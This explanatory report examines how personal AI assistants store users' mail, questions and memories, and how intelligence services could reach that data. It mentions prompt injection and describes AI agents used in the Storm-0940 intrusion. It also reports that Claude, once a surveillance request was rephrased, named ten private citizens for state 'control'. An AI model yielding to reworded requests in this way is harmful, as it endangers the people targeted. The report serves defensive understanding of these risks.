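# Personal AI assistants as targets for state intelligence collection

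## What is a personal AI assistant, and where does its data sit?

A personal AI assistant is a language-model system that reads a person's email, calendar, files or chats and can act in those accounts for them. Microsoft 365 Copilot, Google's Gemini in Workspace, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude can all do this. When a user types "prepare me for tomorrow's meeting", the assistant finds the calendar entry, looks up the people invited, pulls the relevant emails and drafts a briefing. The company that runs the assistant (its provider) then holds some of that material. Intelligence services already collect email, and an assistant that has read a mailbox and stored the main points gives them another source.

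Older voice assistants mostly dealt with one service at a time, playing a song or reading out the weather. Privacy International's *Your future AI Assistant still needs to earn your trust* (2025) explains that to book a restaurant and invite a book club, a newer assistant needs access to messages, contacts, calendar and location together. Users can now grant that access easily. Anthropic offers its Gmail, Calendar and Drive links to every Claude user, and Notebookcheck reports that ChatGPT subscribers on most paid plans have been able to connect several Google accounts at once since 28 August 2026. It is harder to document how many people use these links, because surveys of AI use tend to count everyone who has typed a question into a chatbot, a much larger group than the people who have connected a mailbox.

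For example, a trade official in an EU country might ask a US provider's assistant to prepare her for tomorrow's meeting with a foreign delegation about tariffs. Her ministry keeps its mail and documents in a tenant, one organisation's separate area within a shared cloud service such as Microsoft 365.

### One request, step by step

Before the official can ask anything, she has to set up a connector, the link through which an assistant reaches another service. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) describes how this works in ChatGPT. She signs in directly to the mail service and approves a list of permissions. The mail service then issues an OAuth token, which lets one application into an account on another service without the user's password. OpenAI stores a long-lived token in encrypted form, uses it to get short-lived ones whenever the assistant needs mail, and discards those almost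 immediately after use. The language model never receives any of these tokens, so an attacker is less likely to get one by manipulating the model. The stored token normally lasts until she or an administrator switches the connector off or she loses her own access.

The permissions are broad. OpenAI requests a Gmail permission named "gmail.modify", which GWS Connector (2026), a small open-source tool that requests the same permission, describes as reading, sending and organising email. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* says Claude can search, read, draft, send and forward mail. By default Claude asks before it sends anything, but in "Auto mode" it can send without asking unless an automated check flags the action as risky, and Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions. OpenAI also lets eligible users set up tasks that start whenever a new message arrives in Gmail, even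 if the user is away from the keyboard.

When she types her request, ChatGPT first retrieves lists of candidate items from her calendar and mailbox, then fetches text from the few that look relevant, so it does not copy the whole mailbox. According to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may also send the connected service relevant parts of the conversation and sometimes stored memories. Her mail company, which already holds her mail, can therefore also learn what she was looking for.

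An organisation's administrator can have OpenAI index a shared document store in advance. OpenAI splits the files into chunks, stores the chunks alongside a search index, and updates both every hour. By default, these indexes are stored in US data centres. If the ministry turned this on, a searchable version of its documents would be stored outside the EU even if nobody ever asked a question about them. An ordinary personal connection to Google doesn't create this kind of index.

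The provider then assembles a prompt from her question, the retrieved passages and any stored facts about her, and sends it to the model. Microsoft calls this "grounding", meaning that it connects the response to real information such as the user's emails, files, chats and meetings. According to Microsoft, the prompt that Copilot sends to the model can include text from those files, but Copilot can read only what the user could already open. This restriction does little to limit what Copilot can read for a senior official, who has access to a great deal.

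Providers encrypt data on its way to their servers and on their disks, but their systems decrypt it for processing because the model has to work on readable text. With end-to-end encryption, by contrast, only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message, not the company carrying it. An official who lets a cloud assistant read her end-to-end encrypted chats gives up that protection for whatever the assistant sends to its servers. Protected hardware can limit what a server's operator sees, but ordinary encryption of stored data does not.

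The assistant may also send a few words out as a web search. Microsoft's *Privacy and protections* describes how this works in Copilot Chat, a version that cannot search the user's mail by itself. Microsoft keeps EU users' traffic to the model inside what it calls the EU Data Boundary, but that commitment does not cover the search queries sent to Bing. These queries carry no user or tenant identifiers and usually consist of a few words from the prompt, though even a few words can reveal something about a trade negotiator's work.

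By the time the official sees a briefing on her screen, Microsoft's system has saved the prompt and the response in Exchange, its mail system. *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* (davidrobbins, 2026), a post on Microsoft's security blog, explains that the copy goes into a hidden folder in the user's mailbox. Compliance staff at the ministry can search that folder with eDiscovery, a tool for legal and internal investigations, and export an answer along with the files it refers to.

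Microsoft keeps a separate audit log, which records that the official used Copilot, when, and in which application, but not the text of what she asked. This is roughly the distinction between content and non-content data. Content is what someone wrote or uploaded. Non-content data means account details, such as name, address and payment records, and usually records of when someone used a service. Some logs contain both. OpenAI's app logs for enterprise customers hold the user's email address and the time, but also the search phrase sent to the connected service and the titles and links of the documents it returned. A log entry reading "tariff fallback position, draft 3" would reveal something of substance even without the document.

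The last copy, and the one people are most likely to forget, is in the assistant's memory, which consists of facts about the user that the assistant stores and reuses in later conversations. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) describes a typical design for an office assistant. When an email or invitation arrives, the assistant processes it and writes the result to memory as a summary, a list of facts, a record of steps that worked, or the verbatim text. It then tags the entry and links it to related ones. After tomorrow's briefing, the official's assistant might store that she leads the tariff talks and which colleague drafts her positions.

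In ChatGPT, connected apps such as Gmail can add to this memory, though some sources and workflows block new entries. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it. The memory summary shown to users may also omit details that ChatGPT still uses. Microsoft stores each Copilot memory as a contact card in another hidden mailbox folder. These cards include facts the user asked Copilot to save and details inferred from past chats. davidrobbins notes that, as of May 2026, an employer's retention rules did not apply to the cards, so they stayed until the user or an administrator removed them. In August, Microsoft (2026) still listed retention controls for them as in development.

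### How long the copies last

Most of the data that the official's request creates is kept for as long as the conversation is. When Claude retrieves mail and files, Anthropic stores them on its own servers and keeps them with the chat. OpenAI keeps connected-app data until the user deletes the conversation that used it. The retention periods for conversations come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* and the current documentation of Microsoft and Google.

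| Product | How long a conversation lasts | What can extend that | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user or a workspace policy deletes it, then up to 30 days | Security needs or legal obligations | OpenAI |
| Claude for organisations | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | A flag for breaking usage rules (up to two years) or legal obligations | Anthropic |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Until the user or the employer's policy deletes it; even a one-day policy can take 16 days | A legal hold or a second retention policy | Microsoft |
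| Gemini in Workspace | Three months, 18 months or three years of inactivity, if the administrator sets a limit | The administrator can choose to keep it indefinitely | Google |

The exceptions on the right may be easy to underestimate. A court order in the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI has already overridden the company's normal deletion of chats. A 30-day deletion promise also doesn't help users who never delete anything, which probably describes most people.

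Consumer accounts have their own terms. If a Claude user allows training on their chats, Anthropic can keep a de-identified copy for up to five years, according to its *How long do you store my data?* Anthropic excludes data taken directly from the Google connectors, but not Claude's answers that repeat details from it. Google deletes activity in the consumer Gemini app after 18 months by default, according to Google's *Gemini*. Defra, the British environment department, warns its staff in *Google Gemini* that Google may keep anonymised copies of chats selected for human review for up to three years.

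Some business customers could once prevent the model provider from storing their data through "zero data retention" agreements. Since 9 June 2026, this is no longer possible for Anthropic's strongest models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires these models' prompts and outputs to be kept for 30 days on every platform that sells them, because some misuse, including state-sponsored espionage, can only be detected across many requests. Anthropic's staff cannot read the retained text by default. A small group of approved reviewers can do so through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

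### Three arrangements

Where this data sits depends on who runs the assistant. If the ministry uses Copilot with Microsoft mail, or Gemini with Google's, the company that already holds the mailbox also runs the assistant, so no new company gets the data. But that company now holds the official's questions and the assistant's answers and stored memories of her, as well as her mail.

If she connects ChatGPT or Claude to that same mailbox, a second company holds a token that opens the account and a growing set of excerpts from it, which the company keeps under its own retention rules. If she deletes an email from her mailbox, a passage from it can survive in an old chat. OpenAI tells users that disconnecting the account stops future access through that connection but leaves existing chats, saved files and memories where they are. An intelligence service can now target either company, and the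 two have different security practices and may be subject to different legal systems.

The official could also run the assistant on her own machine. The best-known example is OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own computers. GWS Connector, a smaller tool, keeps its tokens in the computer's password store and sends requests directly to Google, not through the developer's servers. But many people who run such tools still use a model hosted by a cloud provider, which receives every passage the model works on. Anthropic normally deletes inputs and outputs within 30 days for customers who use Claude through its programming interface. The official can avoid leaving a copy with the provider only by running the model on her own hardware.

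Storing an assistant's data on the user's laptop still makes the laptop worth stealing. Microsoft's Recall, a Windows feature, takes frequent snapshots of the screen and stores them on the device so that the user can search them later. According to Privacy International, the first version, in 2024, built a database of nearly everything the user had seen, including messages since deleted from the original app. Microsoft then added encryption and made the feature optional. When the security researcher Kevin Beaumont looked again in April 2025, he confirmed those improvements but found that Recall still captured disappearing messages and that a PIN was enough to open the store. End-to-end encryption doesn't protect these messages from Recall, because the snapshot is taken after the device has decrypted them.

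### Four routes to the data

An intelligence service that wants the official's briefing, or the material behind it, has four routes.

- It can compel the provider, through lawful access: a government's legal power to obtain data from a company that holds it.
- It can break in, by stealing a password or token or by getting into the systems of the provider, the ministry or the official herself.
- It can trick the assistant with a prompt injection, which is text placed in an email, page or file that a model wrongly treats as an instruction.
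- It can buy the data from third parties, such as data brokers or the makers of apps that received it through a connector.

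## Why would an intelligence service want what an assistant holds?

Warnings about AI assistants and espionage often claim both that an assistant gathers more about a person in one place than a mailbox does and that AI makes stolen data easier to analyse. Easier analysis would affect the trade official even if she had never used an assistant, because an intelligence service can run its own model over her stolen email. The service has a reason to target an assistant only if the assistant holds something her email doesn't, or is easier to get into.

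### What an assistant adds to a mailbox

An assistant brings together records that otherwise sit in separate services. *AI Agents and Memory*, an essay from the US think tank New America, says that an agent renewing a driving licence might need the person's calendar, medical records and bank statements, and would hold that data as it moved between apps. A spy would normally have to get into the calendar, clinic and bank separately. Combining records helps a spy more when they were scattered to begin with. The trade official's mail, calendar and files already sit in one Microsoft tenant, so a thief with broad access to that tenant can combine them without Copilot. A private person who links several companies' services to one chatbot creates a collection that probably didn't exist before.

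Users' questions and drafts are likely to matter more to an intelligence service than their email, because they show what someone is considering, while email records what they decided to tell someone else. An official in a negotiation, for example, might ask her assistant what her side would lose by dropping a demand, or have it draft a concession that she then discards. The question and the draft might never appear in her email.

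People reveal a lot to AI assistants, including people with good reason to be careful. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report published in September, describes three Iranian propaganda operations whose staff hid behind VPNs and foreign phone numbers. They still repeatedly named their locations, institutions and roles in conversations with Claude, which helped Anthropic identify them. A cell in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket, test-fired it, and within hours asked Claude why the test had failed. Any intelligence service watching the Yemeni weapons programme would have wanted to see that conversation. Careless users are easier to catch, so we can't tell from these cases how common such disclosures are, but an official with nothing to hide from her provider has less reason to be careful about what she reveals.

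An assistant's memory contains a ready-made profile of the user. Intelligence services want such profiles partly to help them recruit people. In one operation that Anthropic linked to the Chinese government, a user fed Claude messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude turned them into profiles of people in Syria who might be vulnerable because of money trouble, separation from their families or disillusionment. The user then tried to recruit people to report on Uyghur units in the new Syrian army, in some cases for payment. If someone has discussed debts or a failing marriage with an assistant, its memory may hold much the same information in shorter form. That information may also be wrong, since some stored memories are the model's inferences.

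An assistant also has standing permission to act. A stolen copy of a mailbox includes no mail that arrives after the theft, but an assistant connected to the mailbox can keep fetching new mail and can often send it too. An outsider who manages to steer the assistant could use that permission to find documents and pass them on. A stolen password or token can also give continuing access to the mailbox, so the assistant's added value over these is that it reaches several accounts at once.

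### Encrypted chats

An assistant that reads end-to-end encrypted messages can expose material that an email thief couldn't otherwise get, because those messages never pass through a mailbox. Signal, a messaging app run by a nonprofit, is popular with journalists and politicians because it encrypts messages this way. Its president, Meredith Whittaker, has been the most prominent critic of giving AI agents access to such chats. She told Nolan (2025), in *AI agents are an ‘existential threat’ to secure messaging*, that an agent acting for a user would need access to that person's Signal contacts and messages, and said "that access is an attack vector".

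In *AI Agent, AI Spy*, a talk for the hacker conference 39C3, Whittaker and her Signal colleague Udbhav Tiwari argue that secure apps depend on the operating system to stay neutral. An app's designers can encrypt messages and keep very little data, but an operating system that captures the screen, as Microsoft's Recall does, can record those messages without breaking the encryption. It may then store what it captures from Signal with financial and health data from other apps, so a single break-in could expose most of a person's life.

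Whittaker later applied the argument to Microsoft's Copilot. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, had predicted that it would do people's Christmas shopping by following family group chats to learn who wanted what. According to The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’*, Whittaker listed the access this would require, including her credit card, browser, calendar, Signal and the ability to message her siblings, and called it "a kind of a backdoor". The word usually means hidden access that a manufacturer has built in, whereas here the user grants the access herself. But Whittaker's siblings haven't agreed to it, and her assistant would read their messages too.

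Meta, which owns WhatsApp, says that its AI features run only when users choose to use them and that its assistant cannot read messages unless someone explicitly sends them to it. That is a reasonable answer for an assistant inside a chat app, but it doesn't cover an operating system that reads the whole screen. Some users also want assistants that can read the screen. In *Signal blocks AI assistants from snooping on your encrypted messages*, Cluley acknowledges that people may find it convenient when a phone's assistant sees a date on the screen and adds it to their calendar.

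App makers can also restrict what assistants see. SC Media's *Signal blocks AI agents from accessing private messages* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Signal changed its iOS and Android apps to block assistants such as Gemini and Siri, by default, from taking screenshots of conversations. In *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Klosowski (2026) called the change a useful new barrier. Users can turn it off, and Signal says it still lacks robust tools against agents, particularly on macOS. Tiwari and Whittaker would prefer operating systems to let developers mark an app as sensitive, which would keep agents out unless the user allowed them in. They also want people to be able to grant or refuse access one app at a time.

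Another answer is to build an assistant whose operator can't read the conversations. Moxie Marlinspike, who created Signal, now runs Confer. *Marlinspike says AI safety builds 'a machinery of mass surveillance'* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as a chatbot whose conversations only the user can read. An intelligence service couldn't get readable chats from the provider of such an assistant, but it could still get them from a phone it controlled.

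An agent can expose Signal messages to spies who haven't taken over the phone, because it can put the text elsewhere, such as on a provider's servers or in a badly configured home installation. Spies who already have spyware on the phone can read the messages there, so an agent gives them nothing new. CyberInsider's *Signal president warns AI agents are making encryption irrelevant* reports that the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found exposed installations of Clawdbot, an early name for OpenClaw, linked directly to encrypted messengers such as Signal. Whittaker's warning applies most clearly to setups like these and to agents built into operating systems. Someone who has only connected Gmail to ChatGPT hasn't exposed any Signal messages.

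### What it costs to read a stolen mailbox

The claim about cheaper analysis is easier to quantify. Suppose a service has stolen 60,000 emails, about four years' worth at 40 a day. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each email averages 300 tokens, the mailbox contains 18 million tokens.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the company's most capable generally available model at $8 per million input tokens, so reading the whole mailbox once would cost $144. OpenAI charges $10 per million for GPT-6 Astra and $0.10 for the much smaller GPT-6 Luna. *Models & Pricing* lists V4 Flash, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, at $0.22 or $0.44, depending on the time of day. Companies charge more for the text a model writes, so the last cost column below includes the cost of writing a 50-token note, roughly a sentence or two, on each email.

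| Model | Reading 18 million tokens | Reading, plus a short note on each email | Price list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $180 | $330 | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $144 | $264 | Anthropic |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $3.96 to $7.92 | $5.94 to $11.88 | DeepSeek |
| GPT-6 Luna | $1.80 | $3.30 | OpenAI |

An analyst who spent half a minute on each message would need 500 hours, or about twelve and a half working weeks. At an assumed $50 an hour, that would cost $25,000. Fable 5.2 would still cost far less under quite different assumptions. If it wrote ten times as much about each email, the total would be $1,344.

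The comparison somewhat overstates the model's advantage, because an analyst wouldn't read all 60,000 emails in order. Analysts have long been able to search for names and keywords and read only the results. A model's advantage is that it can find what a keyword search misses, such as a hint that two colleagues have fallen out, and can read languages the analyst doesn't know. Someone still has to check what it finds. The mailbox is also too big to process all at once, since even V4 Flash accepts at most a million tokens. The service would have to split the mailbox up and combine the notes on each part, and could miss connections between distant messages.

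A spy agency may not want to send stolen mail to a foreign company. It can instead run a model on its own hardware, in which case the company's list prices are only a rough guide to its costs.

The saving matters most when a service has many mailboxes to read. At half a minute per message, reading 1,000 mailboxes of this size would occupy about 250 analysts for a year, while GPT-6 Luna could read and annotate them for about $3,300. At that price, it becomes worth reading mailboxes that were never worth an analyst's time, such as those of a minister's former assistant or a negotiator's spouse.

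### How state bodies have used Claude

State bodies are already automating this kind of work. Between January and July 2026, Anthropic found and banned accounts that state-aligned groups, their contractors and commercial vendors had used for surveillance. In China, according to the report, a religious affairs intelligence unit had shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office, which used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Its targets included Catholic cardinals, Presbyterian leaders in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhists and members of Falun Gong. The office had Claude fill in a standard template on each person, including a section for *zhuashou*, or "grab handles", meaning leverage officials could use against them.

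An Iranian unit used Claude to help analyse 155,216 tweets and identified 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design Lakana 360, a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. A language model in the platform writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number an officer enters, and the consultant set the warrant check for this feature to be off by default. The models that write the dossiers run on local machines, so Anthropic's ban on the consultant's account didn't stop the platform.

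Claude refused some requests, but not reliably. It declined to produce a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the Chinese authorities' term for suppressing unrest. After the user rephrased the request, Claude produced guidance naming ten private citizens to target for "control", which could mean coercive questioning or close monitoring.

In nearly every case, the operators went after the same diaspora and dissident communities that their governments had long targeted. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, similarly says in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that AI is making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient rather than fundamentally changing whom governments target. He also said that some users had moved to open-source models once Anthropic's safeguards became too much trouble. He seems right about which communities are at risk,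 but a government could watch many more people in each. The Chinese religious affairs office was already compiling material on private citizens as well as cardinals.

Anthropic sees only what people do with its own products, and it chose the most notable cases, so the report can't show how widespread the practice is. The surveillance cases drew mostly on public posts, group chats and phone records. The closest match to the stolen mailbox is elsewhere in the report, where Russia-linked hackers used AI to sort the mail they had taken. These cases are good evidence that states use AI to analyse what they collect, but they don't show a state collecting data from someone's personal assistant.

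### If the service already has the mailbox

Cheap analysis can also be a reason not to target assistants. A service that already has a trade official's mailbox can run its own model over it and produce a summary of her for a few dollars. That summary can be more useful to the service than what her assistant holds. The assistant stores what helps her prepare for meetings, but the service can have its model look for who resents her, where she is short of money and which of her positions have changed recently.

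This objection is largely correct for many people, such as officials who do nearly all their work by email and use an assistant mainly to find and summarise it. The service can work out their contacts, routines, past positions and colleagues' roles from the messages, and from calendars and shared files if its access covers them. It would also gain little from an assistant that someone rarely uses.

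Copilot keeps its records in the user's own mailbox, so an intruder with a compliance administrator's powers might be able to take them along with the mail. An intelligence service would still learn something new from an official's questions to Copilot, but it wouldn't need to attack a separate company to get them.

The objection is much weaker for someone who thinks through decisions with ChatGPT or Claude, because running a model over her email won't recover the questions and abandoned drafts she left with the provider, or deleted emails that survive only in her old chats. It fails most clearly for people who keep sensitive matters out of email. A journalist might use email for invoices and Signal for sources. An assistant that summarised the journalist's Signal chats could reveal sources that a spy wouldn't find in the mailbox. The objection also assumes that the service has the mailbox.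 If it doesn't, the assistant may be another way to get some of the same email.

How much a service would value the remaining material depends on what the service lacks. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, gives one practitioner's view. Thomas Mulligan, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, served in the CIA from 2008 to 2014, including as a case officer (an officer who recruits and runs human sources). He writes for himself, not the agency, and mostly about what services should do rather than what they are doing.

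Mulligan expects AI to make technical collection, such as intercepting calls or analysing satellite images, cheap and widely available. He compares this to horse betting, where gamblers who used statistical models in the 1980s made fortunes from people who relied on instinct. Now every serious gambler has the models, so the advantage increasingly comes from human insight again. He argues that human sources will likewise become more valuable because they can supply what widely available technology can't, such as information in systems with no network connection and the intentions of foreign leaders.

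Mulligan writes about human sources, but personal assistants may complicate his example of leaders' intentions. A minister who rehearses options with a chatbot creates a written record of thoughts that a spy could once have learned only from someone close to the minister. That record would be valuable for the reason Mulligan gives, since rivals with equally good models and the same stolen email wouldn't have it.

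The data an assistant holds could also help case officers work with human sources. Mulligan suggests that before meeting a source, a case officer could give a model the person's social media posts, secret cables and the political background, and the model would advise on what language to use, which topics to avoid, what objections to expect and how to dress. An assistant's stored memory of the person would be useful material for the same exercise.

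Chats with an assistant are also easy to misread. The trade official might ask about dropping a tariff demand because she plans to drop it, because she expects the other side to suggest it, or because her minister asked an idle question. Mulligan sees a similar problem with intercepted phone calls, since a government could use AI to hide each genuine call among ten fakes. He expects services to rely on human sources to identify the real calls. A service reading the official's chats might likewise need one of her colleagues to explain what she meant.

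## How have spies already broken into the email and office services that assistants read?

Government hackers have broken into the cloud services that assistants read, mainly Microsoft 365 and Gmail, several times since 2023. In most of the best-documented cases, they got in without the mailbox owner's password by forging a token, taking over an application that already had permission to read the mail, or persuading the victim to create a new way in. None of the cases below involved taking data from a personal AI assistant, but several involved the kind of access that a connected assistant has.

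Many of the names come from Microsoft, which calls Chinese groups "Typhoon", Russian groups "Blizzard" and groups it is still studying "Storm" followed by a number.

### Storm-0558 forges its way into Microsoft mail

On 15 May 2023, hackers began using forged access tokens to read email at about 25 organisations, including government agencies. Microsoft's *Analysis of Storm-0558 techniques for unauthorized email access* (2023) attributes the campaign to a group that the company judged, with moderate confidence, to be based in China and engaged in espionage. The group worked Chinese office hours, Monday to Friday. It had previously targeted mostly US and European diplomatic, economic and legislative bodies, along with people connected to Taiwan or the Uyghurs.

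When someone signs in, Microsoft issues a token and signs it with a secret key. The mail service checks the signature and admits whoever presents the token. Storm-0558 had obtained one of these keys, so it could produce valid tokens for other people's accounts. The key was inactive and meant only for consumer accounts, but an error in Microsoft's code made the business mail service accept it too. Strong passwords and second sign-in checks did not protect the victims.

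A customer alerted Microsoft to unusual mailbox access on 16 June, a month after the campaign began. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated the break-in, identified the customer as the US State Department. The department's staff had written their own alert using a detailed mail log, which Microsoft then sold only with its more expensive licences. Microsoft's investigators first assumed that the hackers were stealing genuine tokens from infected devices, and took several days to work out that the tokens were forged. The hackers had signed business tokens with a consumer key, which no Microsoft system does, so the investigators could then pick out their other requests.

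The board counted 22 organisations and more than 500 people among the victims, IT Brew (2024) reports. They included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, according to Urgent Communications' *Microsoft Exchange state-linked hack entirely preventable, cyber review board finds*.

*US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (Schneier, 2024) quotes the board's conclusion that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". The board called Microsoft's security culture inadequate and blamed a series of avoidable errors. When the board reported, Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key.

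Copilot was not yet on general sale in mid-2023, but a similar forgery today might also expose the Copilot prompts and answers saved in each mailbox.

### Midnight Blizzard and Silk Typhoon take over applications

A few months later, Russian hackers read Microsoft's own email. Microsoft calls the group Midnight Blizzard, and Western intelligence agencies attribute it to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*).

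Microsoft disclosed in January 2024 that the group had guessed the password of an old test account, which had no second sign-in check. The hackers used that account to take control of an old test application that still had high-level access to Microsoft's corporate systems. They then used the application to create others with permission to read company mailboxes. They read mail belonging to senior executives and to security and legal staff, and seem to have started by looking for what Microsoft knew about the group. Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January, about six weeks after it began. In April the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, said the hackers had also obtained correspondence between Microsoft and federal agencies.

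The group had broken into one unimportant account, then used a forgotten application's permissions to gain the rest of its access. Silk Typhoon, which Microsoft describes as a Chinese state espionage group, has used other organisations' applications in much the same way. Microsoft (2025) reported in March that the group had taken over applications that victims had already approved and added its own passwords to them. It then used the applications to copy email and files through Microsoft Graph, the interface that outside software uses to read Microsoft 365 data. It sometimes created new applications with names that resembled legitimate services.

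From late 2024, Silk Typhoon also broke into cloud application providers, data management companies and firms that manage administrators' passwords, stole access keys and used them to enter customers' systems. These customers were mostly state and local governments and IT companies. The hackers looked for material on US government policy, law enforcement investigations and subjects of interest to China. Microsoft identified the methods by analysing what the group did after breaking in, and did not say how many victims there were.

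### An app password and a chatbot's tokens

In June 2025, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, described an attack on Keir Giles, a British expert on Russia. Someone posing as a US State Department official wrote to Giles and invited him to a consultation. After several weeks of friendly emails, the sender gave him instructions for joining what looked like a government platform. Following them, he created app-specific passwords for his Google accounts and sent them to the attacker. Google offers these passwords for older mail programs that can't handle a second sign-in check, so anyone who has one can keep reading the mailbox without passing that check.

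Google linked the hackers to Midnight Blizzard with low confidence and said it had re-secured the accounts. It had seen the same group approach other academics and critics of Russia. This method takes far more work per victim than forging tokens, but it doesn't need a flaw in Google's systems, because victims grant access themselves.

Two months later, thieves stole tokens from Drift, a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many of these companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep sales records, and some had connected it to their Google mail. The thieves used the tokens to copy data from the companies' Salesforce accounts for about ten days in August 2025, and to read mail in what Google called a very small number of accounts. Google estimated that the theft may have affected more than 700 organisations. Salesloft, which sells Drift,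 later traced the theft to an earlier break-in at its account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code.

Google did not attribute the Drift theft to any state, and the FBI described the group behind it as cybercriminals in a warning that September. The theft therefore isn't evidence of what spies have done, but it is the closest precedent for a theft of assistant tokens, because Drift was an AI chat product and the thieves used the tokens it held to access its customers' other accounts.

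### Russia-linked hackers read drone makers' mail

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes how a Russia-linked group used Claude in attacks on more than 20 government, intelligence, diplomatic and defence organisations. Anthropic said the activity aligned with Midnight Blizzard. The group repeatedly targeted Ukrainian government, military and diplomatic staff. It also broke into hotel Wi-Fi providers to redirect travellers to servers it controlled. Microsoft had separately linked this activity to a branch of Midnight Blizzard.

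Martin reports that the group got into mailboxes at two makers of drone components, then stole the complete development kit for a drone vision system from a company that builds military drones. The group had Claude reverse-engineer the system, which revealed its design, parts list and suppliers, along with details of an unannounced product.

Anthropic could observe the group only because the group was using Claude. David Agranovich, a former US National Security Council official who now works at Google, warned that companies would stop publishing such findings unless they had incentives or legal requirements to do so.

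### Storm-0940 and the ConnectWise applications

In October 2026, hackers used a stolen application credential and AI agents in an attack. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the attack to Storm-0940, a group it describes as aligned with the Chinese state. The group has been active since 2021 and mainly steals data. Its targets have included government, military, legal, media and semiconductor organisations, as well as think tanks.

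ConnectWise is an American company whose software is used mostly by IT firms that run other organisations' technology. One of its products, Cloud Backup, copies a customer's email, files and Teams chats so that the customer can restore them after an accident or attack. *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* (Zorz, 2026) explains that an administrator at each customer approves a broad set of permissions once. The backup software then has its own identity in the customer's tenant and can read and write data without anyone signing in.

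ConnectWise's credential for Cloud Backup worked in every tenant that had approved the software. Anyone who had it could enter any of those tenants as the backup service without guessing a password or passing a second sign-in check.

The group had first tried guessing passwords. Over four days ending on 14 October, it made more than 151,000 unsuccessful attempts on 327 accounts at eight organisations, according to Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*. The next day it began entering tenants as ConnectWise's software.

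Huntress, a security company that monitors small and medium-sized businesses, saw the sign-ins on the morning of 15 October. They came from a hosting company's address instead of the Microsoft cloud systems that Cloud Backup normally uses. ConnectWise noticed suspicious activity in its network that day and found the misuse of its application identities on 17 October, according to *Microsoft: Chinese State Actor Used AI to Compromise ConnectWise Tenants* (Coker, 2026). ConnectWise then took Cloud Backup and two related services offline. On 21 October, Microsoft blamed Storm-0940.

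Huntress also found a narrower set of attempts on 16 tenants working on policy, national security, trade and critical minerals. Decipher's *Ongoing Microsoft 365 Campaign Abuses ConnectWise App* (2026) quotes a Huntress analyst who said that all of these attempts failed and that most of the 16 didn't use ConnectWise products. The stolen credential couldn't give access to a tenant where the ConnectWise application wasn't installed. The targets suggest that the group wanted government and policy material.

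### What the AI agents did

The hackers ran much of the campaign with ARTEX, a free, open-source framework for penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). ARTEX coordinates several AI agents, can use any language model, and is designed to run an attack with little human help, from surveying the target to extracting its data. The agents add each system and weakness they find to a shared map. Coker notes that CrowdStrike, another security company, had already reported an attacker based in China using ARTEX to steal data from South Korean financial firms. Microsoft says that groups in several regions now use ARTEX.

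Storm-0940 had been using ARTEX against hundreds of organisations since at least September. IntelFusions' *China-aligned hackers used AI agents in ConnectWise breach* (2026) reports that in multiple attacks, the group gained privileged access to an organisation's cloud systems less than three hours after first targeting it. A privileged account can change other people's permissions and often open their data, so defenders who check their alerts once a day would have been too late.

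In some ConnectWise customers' tenants, the agents then explored the user directory, changed groups and administrator roles, and added new credentials to applications. Those credentials can keep working after ConnectWise has replaced the stolen one. Microsoft told customers that agents can work around the clock and try several ways of getting in at once.

It is less clear how much of the speed came from AI. The sign-ins that Huntress recorded moved through customers' tenants in a fixed order, a few seconds apart, which an ordinary script with a list of targets can do. Huntress' *AI, Scripts, Operator* describes its data as consistent with Microsoft's account, with a person steering scripted tools. The agents probably helped most after the sign-in, when each tenant was different and someone had to decide what to do next. The stolen credential mattered more than the agents in getting the group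 in, since its automated password guessing had failed.

### How many organisations did Storm-0940 get into?

Most headlines about the attack used Microsoft's figure of more than 2,250 tenants, which counts the tenants the group tried to enter. *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI* (Burke, 2026) points out that Microsoft did not disclose how many attempts succeeded. Huntress published smaller numbers for the tenants it could see.

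| Tenants | What the number covers | Who counted | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 2,250 | Attempted sign-ins with ConnectWise's application credentials | Microsoft | Burke |
| More than 1,000 | Sign-in activity from the attackers' infrastructure | Huntress | Burke |
| More than 300 | Sign-ins that appeared to succeed, some of which gave no access | Huntress | Burke |
| At least 162 | Confirmed unauthorised sign-ins by 16 October | Huntress | Zorz |

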